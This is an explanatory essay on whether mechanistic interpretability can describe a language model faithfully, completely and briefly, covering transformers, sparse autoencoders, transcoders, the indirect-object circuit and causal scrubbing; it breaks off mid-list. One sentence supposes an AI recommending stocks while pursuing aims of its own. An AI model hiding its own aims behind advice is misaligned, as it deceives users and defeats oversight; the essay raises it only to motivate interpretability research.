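# Can mechanistic interpretability describe a language model's behaviour faithfully and completely?

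## What a language model computes and how researchers describe it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which are adjusted during training rather than written by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and the network's capabilities come out of it, so a developer can have a working system without knowing how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim in its strong form as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal notation for sketching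 algorithms. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this for a language model.

### From text to the next token

A language model takes in a text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary is fixed, usually at tens of thousands of tokens or more. The model's weights are numbers learned during training, and after training they stay the same for every text. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from the weights and a particular text, so they change with the input.

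Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. First, the model looks up each token in a table of weights and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case). This vector, called the embedding, is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it.

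A layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Write $H_{k-1}$ for the residual streams of all the tokens as they enter layer $k$. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the layer's update is then

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k).$$

The formula omits some details, such as a rescaling of the stream before each part, but it fits most models whose design is public.

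Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token $i$, a head computes scores $A_{ij}$ over that token and the ones before it; the scores add up to one. The head then adds to token $i$'s stream

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, and the fixed matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how the copy enters the stream at its destination. If a name occurs early in a text, for example, a head can carry information about it to a much later position, where it raises the probability that the name comes again.

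The MLP works on each token separately. It is a collection of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron $i$ in today's gated MLPs as

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i.$$

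Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve that pushes negative values towards zero. The factor $\sigma(g_i)$ therefore acts as a gate that lets $u_i$ through on some inputs and blocks it on others. This makes the neuron nonlinear, so the combined effect of two changes to the stream can be very different from the sum of their separate effects. Much of the difficulty of interpreting language models comes from this nonlinearity.

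After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors considered a transformer with an embedding and an unembedding but no layers. Such a model can learn only how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything subtler has to come from the layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 of them.

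A forward pass gives probabilities for only the next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, and each pass depends on the tokens picked before it.

### Features, circuits and the trouble with neurons

The field's basic vocabulary comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that its basic units are features. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one neuron) that responds to something meaningful, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1's car detector draws on detectors for wheels and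 windows. Researchers on language models use "circuit" for any subset of a network's parts, including attention heads, and connections that they believe carries out one task.

Researchers have never settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three candidates and thought it unwise to commit to one too early. Bereska and Gavves require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors, and they allow features that mean nothing to a human. The definitions share the idea that a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations.

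Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't treat each neuron as one feature even though the architecture already separates neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The problem compounds along a circuit. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, their connection amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

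How mixed a neuron's meaning looks depends partly on whether one judges it by its inputs or by its effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are a strange mixture, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

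The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Using these extra directions causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out the faint false signals.

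Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed the effect in a toy network small enough to inspect in full. They trained it to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. Whether real language models do the same remains a hypothesis, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence for that hypothesis.

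### Stand-ins for the parts nobody can read

If features overlap in the neurons, researchers need some way to pull them apart. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. From the stream vector $h$ at some layer it computes

$$z = \phi(W^{\mathrm{enc}} h + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(h) = W^{\mathrm{dec}} z + b^{\mathrm{dec}} \approx h.$$

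The list $z$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$. The function $\phi$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that on any given token most features are off. Each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the output adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their entries in $z$. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, so as to minimise

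$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of the absolute values in $z$ penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Researchers then label each feature by collecting the texts on which it is active and summarising what they have in common. They now largely automate this work.

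An SAE identifies features at one place in the network, but it does not show how they affect features later in the network. Observing both features is not enough, since they can be active together without either causing the other. Researchers therefore delete an internal value, or replace it with one from another run, and observe what changes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature before an MLP that responds to Polish surnames and a feature after the MLP that may depend on it. To test this, a researcher can run the model on a text without such a surname, patch in the value that the surname feature had on a text with one, and see whether the later feature becomes active.

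A positive result holds for that text, but on another text an English surname might activate the same later feature, or the Polish one might not. Finding a general rule would require following the computation through the MLP itself. SAEs help little with this because an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

Dunefsky and colleagues developed the transcoder to get around this. It has the same form as an SAE but a different target. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the MLP's input $h'$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

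$$\mathrm{TC}(h') = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\, \phi(W^{\mathrm{enc}} h' + b^{\mathrm{enc}}) + b^{\mathrm{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The training objective changes only in that the squared error now compares $\mathrm{TC}(h')$ with $\mathrm{MLP}(h')$. What this buys is a simple rule for how features in different layers connect. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ adds to the stream, and let $e_j$ be the row of a later transcoder's encoder that determines how strongly feature $j$ responds. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ on a given token is

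$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the product in brackets, which is computed from the weights, describes the connection on every input. Applying the same method to the embedding table shows which tokens would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so a researcher can see that the feature concerns surnames, mostly Polish ones, before running the model on any text.

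Transcoders have since grown large; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of all the later ones. Researchers call a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs a replacement model, and many published circuits are circuits of a replacement model.

A transcoder only approximates the MLP, and, as Ladner and Althoff stress, findings about a replacement hold for the language model only to the extent that the two compute the same thing. Studying neurons requires no replacement, and some researchers have recently returned to them, encouraged by results such as those in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), where Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

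### Faithful, complete and short

In one sense, a language model's weights and the code that runs them already describe its computation exactly and completely, but nobody can read that description. GPT-2 small has about 120 million weights, which would take nearly four years to read at one per second, and the largest models have trillions. Even reading every weight would not be enough to understand the model. Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs, compares the problem to having a large compiled program without its source code. A programmer can trace every step and observe every value, but still lack the higher-level algorithms that would help a person predict what the program does.

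In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the aim of mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a binary. They made progress on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but wrote that they were still a very long way from doing the same for large models.

Mechanistic interpretability seeks a description that can take the place of the weights. This description must be faithful, complete and short enough for a person to use. A faithful description matches the computation the model actually performs, not only its outputs. Even on a simple task, a description can get the outputs right and the computation wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method from the mathematics of waves. Someone who assumed that it added and carried as people do could have predicted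 its answers but been wrong about how it computed them. A complete description accounts for all of the behaviour in question, leaving out nothing that affects the output.

Meeting two of these demands is much easier than meeting all three. The weights are a faithful and complete description of the model, but not a short one. A well-tested circuit for a single task may be faithful and short, but it covers only a small part of what the model does. Some researchers think that a description of a large language model can have all three properties, given better tools and enough work. Others doubt it and expect the study of a model's internals to yield partial predictive insight, meaning that researchers could predict some of the model's behaviour without describing all of it.

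## Deciding what would count as understanding a network

Whether someone has understood a language model depends on what they wanted to achieve, and researchers haven't agreed on that. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little consensus on an overall framework. Philosophy has no ready standard for the field to use either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) writes that the philosophical study of AI and knowledge is not yet an established field, and that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Anyone judging whether a model has been explained therefore needs to choose a standard first.

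### Four achievements that come apart

A person who claims to understand a network may mean that they can predict its outputs, describe its computation, explain why that computation works, or change what the network does. The rule "repeat what followed this word last time" helps to distinguish these abilities. If a text mentions a Professor Quillane and the word "Professor" comes up again, the rule predicts "Quillane" (treating each word as one token). Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors found attention heads in two-layer transformers that roughly implement this rule. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream. A head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the earlier token that came right after "Professor", which is "Quillane", and raises its probability.

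The best possible predictor of a model would be a lookup table that lists the model's output for every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for texts of only ten tokens would need about $10^{47}$ rows. Someone using the table could predict that "Quillane" comes next in one text and "Adeyemi" in another, but would learn nothing about the heads, or even that the two cases are alike. The repeat rule captures the similarity, but it covers only some tokens. It makes no prediction after a word that is new to the text, and it is usually wrong after "the", since different nouns follow "the" each time.

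A complete description of the computation can be just as unhelpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every network has a trivial explanation, a record of every calculation that leads from an input $x$ to an output $y$. This record is even a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. For the text about the professor, it would contain an enormous number of multiplications, and nobody reading them would learn that the model copies names.

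To explain why the rule works, one has to look outside the network, at how people write. Writers often repeat names, so whatever followed a word last time is a good guess for what will follow it now. Knowing why a rule works matters most when circumstances change. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The prediction fit the data because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed care, those patients would get less of it and the prediction would stop being true. Someone could see exactly how asthma affected the model's predictions, and predict every output correctly, without knowing that the lower risk depended on treatment.

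People can also change a network without understanding it in any of these other ways. Developers do this whenever they train a model further. A researcher who deletes the second-layer head will probably stop the model from repeating "Quillane", even without knowing what the head does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue against settling for prediction because there are too many possible inputs to check. A description of behaviour alone will either leave out a large share of them or lump many cases together, and it is likely to fail on unusual inputs. In their example, an AI recommends a stock. A good track record is some reason to follow the advice, but a poor one if the AI might have aims of its own, in which case the user would want to know the reasons behind the recommendation.

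### Following the computation by hand

Lipton's strictest standard is simulatability. A model meets it if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation needed to produce a prediction in reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the repeat rule, but not for most of the networks that contain it. GPT-2 small needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so working out a single word by hand would take years. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

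On this standard, size matters more than the type of model. Lipton denies that linear models, lists of rules or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also allows two versions of the test, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction, because a decision tree can be huge while each prediction follows only a short path through it.

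Stepping through a calculation, though, probably does not amount to understanding it. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that understanding involves an ability to anticipate what follows from a theory without a full derivation. Someone who has to do 120 million multiplications to find out that the model will output "Quillane" lacks this ability, which knowing the repeat rule would provide. Simulatability seems to be more a limit on how long a description can be than an account of how it gives understanding.

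Lipton's weaker standard, decomposability, is closer to what researchers do with features and circuits. It requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. But the explanation of one part can depend on which other parts are present. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

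### Whether there is anything short to find

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that understanding needs a compact description, and suspect that trained networks may not have one. A few screens of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they understand how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

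Lillicrap and Kording begin their argument with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They estimate that Go has $10^{1600}$ reasonably likely games (800 moves with 100 options each), so a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$. The rules of good play also have a heavy tail, so however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information.

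They expect systems with broader abilities to be even harder to compress, because much of the knowledge in such systems is arbitrary. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them in order to use them. In a language model, the repeat rule resembles the rules of tic-tac-toe, since one line covers every name, including invented ones. The knowledge that "Obama" follows "Barack" in a text that hasn't mentioned him yet is more like the facts about balloons. A complete description has to include both kinds of knowledge, and the arbitrary facts make it long.

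Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend understanding a network through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training minimises) and its learning rule (the procedure that adjusts the weights). This recipe fits on a few pages and is useful for building new systems, but it doesn't provide knowledge of a particular model. The recipe for a transformer contains nothing about repeated names, so a person who knew only the recipe couldn't tell whether a given model had learned the repeat rule. How well anyone understands the recipe is also debatable. Lillicrap and Kording write that practitioners "undeniably" understand the training code, whereas Lipton wrote that the procedures for training deep networks work for reasons nobody knows and come with no guarantee of working on a new problem. They seem to be talking about different things, since practitioners can describe the training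 procedure but can't fully explain why it succeeds.

The two authors qualify their pessimism by allowing that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly. They suggest a demanding sign of success, which is that researchers could then write a powerful network directly, without training. Some evidence suggests that training can produce compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data abruptly starts to do well on new data, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. This is encouraging for tasks that have a short rule to find, but it doesn't help with the balloon example.

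### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers who study a language model have no answer key to compare their findings with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around the same problem in neuroscience by studying something people already understand, the MOS 6502, an early processor chip used in the Apple I. An earlier team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 reconstructed transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the simulation with standard neuroscience methods.

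Electrical engineers know what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction controls a set of registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

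Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 transistors were necessary for just one game. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. The other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the examples shown was directly involved in setting it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the activity of the whole chip was reduced to six signals,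 some of these accurately matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but they revealed little about how the chip processes information.

The deletion experiment is a warning for people who study language models, because deleting parts is one of their main methods too. Suppose a researcher deletes the second-layer head, sees that the model no longer predicts "Quillane", and concludes that this head is the Quillane head. Testing a few other names would expose the mistake. Jonas and Kording could not run this kind of check, and they write that their deletions would have meant more if they could have chosen exactly what code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs, so the study counts against careless deletion experiments more than careful ones. But a language model may also be harder to study than the chip, because people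 designed the chip in modules with names and purposes, and nobody knows whether a trained network divides up so neatly.

Jonas and Kording also consider what would count as success. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had proposed that one understands a system when one can fix it. A related standard is to describe a part's inputs and outputs, and how it turns one into the other, accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Replacement is weak evidence of understanding, because one can train a second network to imitate part of the first without understanding how either network works.

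A third option is to separate levels of analysis, as David Marr and Tomaso Poggio did for vision. Marr's computational level covers what problem a system solves and why its strategy suits that problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers their physical form. For the repeat rule, the computational level is that texts reuse names, so copying is a good way to predict them. The algorithmic level is the pair of heads and what passes between them, and the implementation level is the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation of neural networks. Disputes about whether someone has explained a model are mostly about the algorithmic level. Marr's scheme clarifies which question an explanation addresses, but doesn't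 measure how good the answer is.

### Descriptions that are strictly false

No real model follows the repeat rule exactly. Heads respond by degrees, and other parts of the network also raise and lower the probabilities. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) gives reasons to think that a false rule can still explain something. Scientific models often contain idealisations, which are features that misrepresent what is being modelled. The ideal gas of physics textbooks, for example, consists of molecules with no size. Fleisher, citing Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and others, says philosophers of understanding generally agree that people can gain a great deal of understanding from such models.

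Fleisher uses this to defend methods like LIME, which explains a single decision of a complex model by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases. Critics object that the formula computes its answer in a completely different way from the model and sometimes gets a different answer, so it rationalises the decision rather than explaining it. Fleisher replies that adequate understanding requires neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders and transcoders could make the same reply, since they also study an approximation in place of the original.

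But this defence can excuse too much. It would also cover the mistaken belief that the modular-addition network adds and carries digits, which is harmless only to someone who just wants the network's answers. Whether an idealised description is acceptable depends on the question it is meant to answer, so whoever offers one should state that question and which inaccuracies don't affect the answer.

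### Understanding without a written description

Some understanding may not take the form of a description. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart discusses understanding as a skill that people can learn, and argues that they can use AI to improve their own skills. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried something like this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

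They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations, focusing on those behind its plans over several moves. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and it contained information missing from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which it was prominent and turned these into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Four grandmasters each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The training included no written statement of the concepts. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

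These percentages come from very few puzzles. The first three players had twelve at each stage and the fourth had sixteen. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the training and 24 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also report that one player solved a puzzle on one concept before the training but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on that concept afterwards.

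If the improvement is real, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. They could also explain in chess terms why some of its moves worked. One said a bishop move was clever because it provoked the advance of a pawn that White could later attack. But they did not learn from this how the network arrives at its moves. Similarly, a person who had read enough of a language model's output might come to expect "Quillane" without being able to state the repeat rule. This kind of skill is a form of understanding, but it is of limited use to anyone who has to check a claim about a model, because it can't be inspected for errors the way a written description can.

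The study, in which four grandmasters learned some chess concepts, is at best mild support for a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle holds that, given a good enough explanation, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligent system in some class still to be defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard some version of the principle as necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but offer no argument that it is true.

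### Matching the computation step by step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is stricter than Fleisher's. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions: it must be about the network itself and not a larger system, such as a chatbot with search tools; it must refer to things that really exist in the network; it must trace how causes produce the effect, with no gaps; and it must be falsifiable. The law that all metals expand when heated doesn't meet the condition about causes, but explaining a rod's expansion by its atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart does. The condition about real things conflicts with Fleisher's position because it excludes explanations built on convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations can be useful but don't call them mechanistic.

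They then make the demand for faithfulness precise. Matching the model's outputs alone is behavioural faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs $D$, to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs in } D,$$

where $x_i$ are the model's activations at layer $i$ and $s_i$ are the activations that the explanation implies. The bare repeat rule implies nothing about activations, so at most it can be behaviourally faithful. The account with two heads does make a claim about what the streams contain after the first layer, and researchers can check it.

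Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanatory faithfulness is well defined because the network contains something for an explanation to match. They call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. To argue that it exists and is unique, they adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that their internal representations must correspond to real structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation.

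This is a reason to take a successful explanation seriously, but only weak support for calling it unique, because the argument doesn't rule out two different explanations that both predict the activations well. Success may also come too easily. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis of the time found activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to ask whether the evidence can single out one explanation at all.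 Ayonrinde and Jaburi do require more than plausibility. Their example of an explanation that might meet their standard is the account of modular addition, and they note that some other published explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

The definition also leaves some choices open. The full record of a network's calculations matches every activation, so it has perfect explanatory faithfulness. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compact. A compact explanation will match only approximately, and how close the match must be depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a much closer match than someone who wants to monitor a model or steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret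 a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. So the claim that two heads explain how a model repeats names is not definitely true or false until its author specifies which texts it covers, how to measure the match and how much error is acceptable.

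## Testing whether a description matches the model's own computation

Once an author has said which texts a description covers and how closely it must match the model, other researchers can test it. Most tests of faithfulness follow the same procedure. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the model do what, then chooses a set of inputs and a number that measures the behaviour. The researcher then changes the model's activations in a way whose result the hypothesis predicts (often that nothing will change), and compares the altered model with the intact one. Every step involves choices, and the field has no standard way to make them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still see a need for standardised evaluation and propose their own framework.

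### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The best-known worked example is a study of GPT-2 small by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves it: find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

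They built their sentences from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John", and it ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The model does less well on other measures. It gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a testbed, puts its accuracy at about 80%.

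To find the relevant heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent when the same sentence had three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the answer depended on what that head wrote. Patching caused a sharp drop for three heads near the end of the model. These heads attend to the names, mostly to "Mary", and copy whatever they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. They supported this label with a separate check, in which they put names through each head's copying matrices. The name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

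Working backwards, they next found four heads that influence where the name movers attend. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read from the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first. They depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some of those are induction heads, the usual name for the second-layer head in the repeat rule. Later heads use their output here as a pointer to the first "John", which is not the job induction heads are best known for. The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. One class, the negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely.

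The experiments also refined the simple rule. The S-inhibition heads could pass on either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Using sentences in which these two signals conflicted, Wang and colleagues found that the heads pass on both, and that position has the larger effect. Such details are easily lost. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5 in which the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit. This account is plausible and gives the same answer, but the mechanism differs from the one Wang and colleagues found.

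### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole using mean ablation, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences from the same template with three different names. They considered the circuit faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was small, where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the effect.

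This is a weaker property than matching the model's computation, because it concerns only average outputs. A circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others could still pass. The 26 heads also reach 87% with the help of the MLPs, a large part of the model that Wang and colleagues left running as normal but did not explain. They report that the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

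An unexpected result led Wang and colleagues to their second test. They expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over the copying. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. They suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

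A circuit without the backups could pass the first test and still leave out parts the model is able to use. Wang and colleagues therefore called a circuit complete only if it keeps behaving like the model when both suffer the same damage. (This is completeness for one task, and says nothing about the rest of the model's behaviour.) For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

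should be small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only sample. The gap was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst subsets, adding one element at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original effect. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

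The third criterion, minimality, is meant to catch unnecessary parts. Each head should matter when some set of the others is removed. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original effect. Other published circuits seem to contain more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to several of them and found that, for two, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

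A comparison within the IOI study shows how easy the first test is to pass. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the negative ones, differed from the model by only 0.1, so it matched the average better than the full circuit did. But random damage exposed it as incomplete much more easily. Under the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a weakness in the model. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model more likely to predict "John" by mistake. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

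### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues tested their choice of heads more thoroughly than their account of what those heads do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a way to test both at once and score the whole explanation with a single number. The method is based on the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies that many of the network's activations are interchangeable. For example, if part of the network only detects whether a number is above 3, replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 should not affect the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows at once and measures how well the network still performs.

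Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and must determine whether the first or the second is above 3. Suppose part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another random input that agrees about the first number, such as (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also above 3.
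3. Replace B's activation in the same way, using a different input whose second number is above 3.
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input at all.
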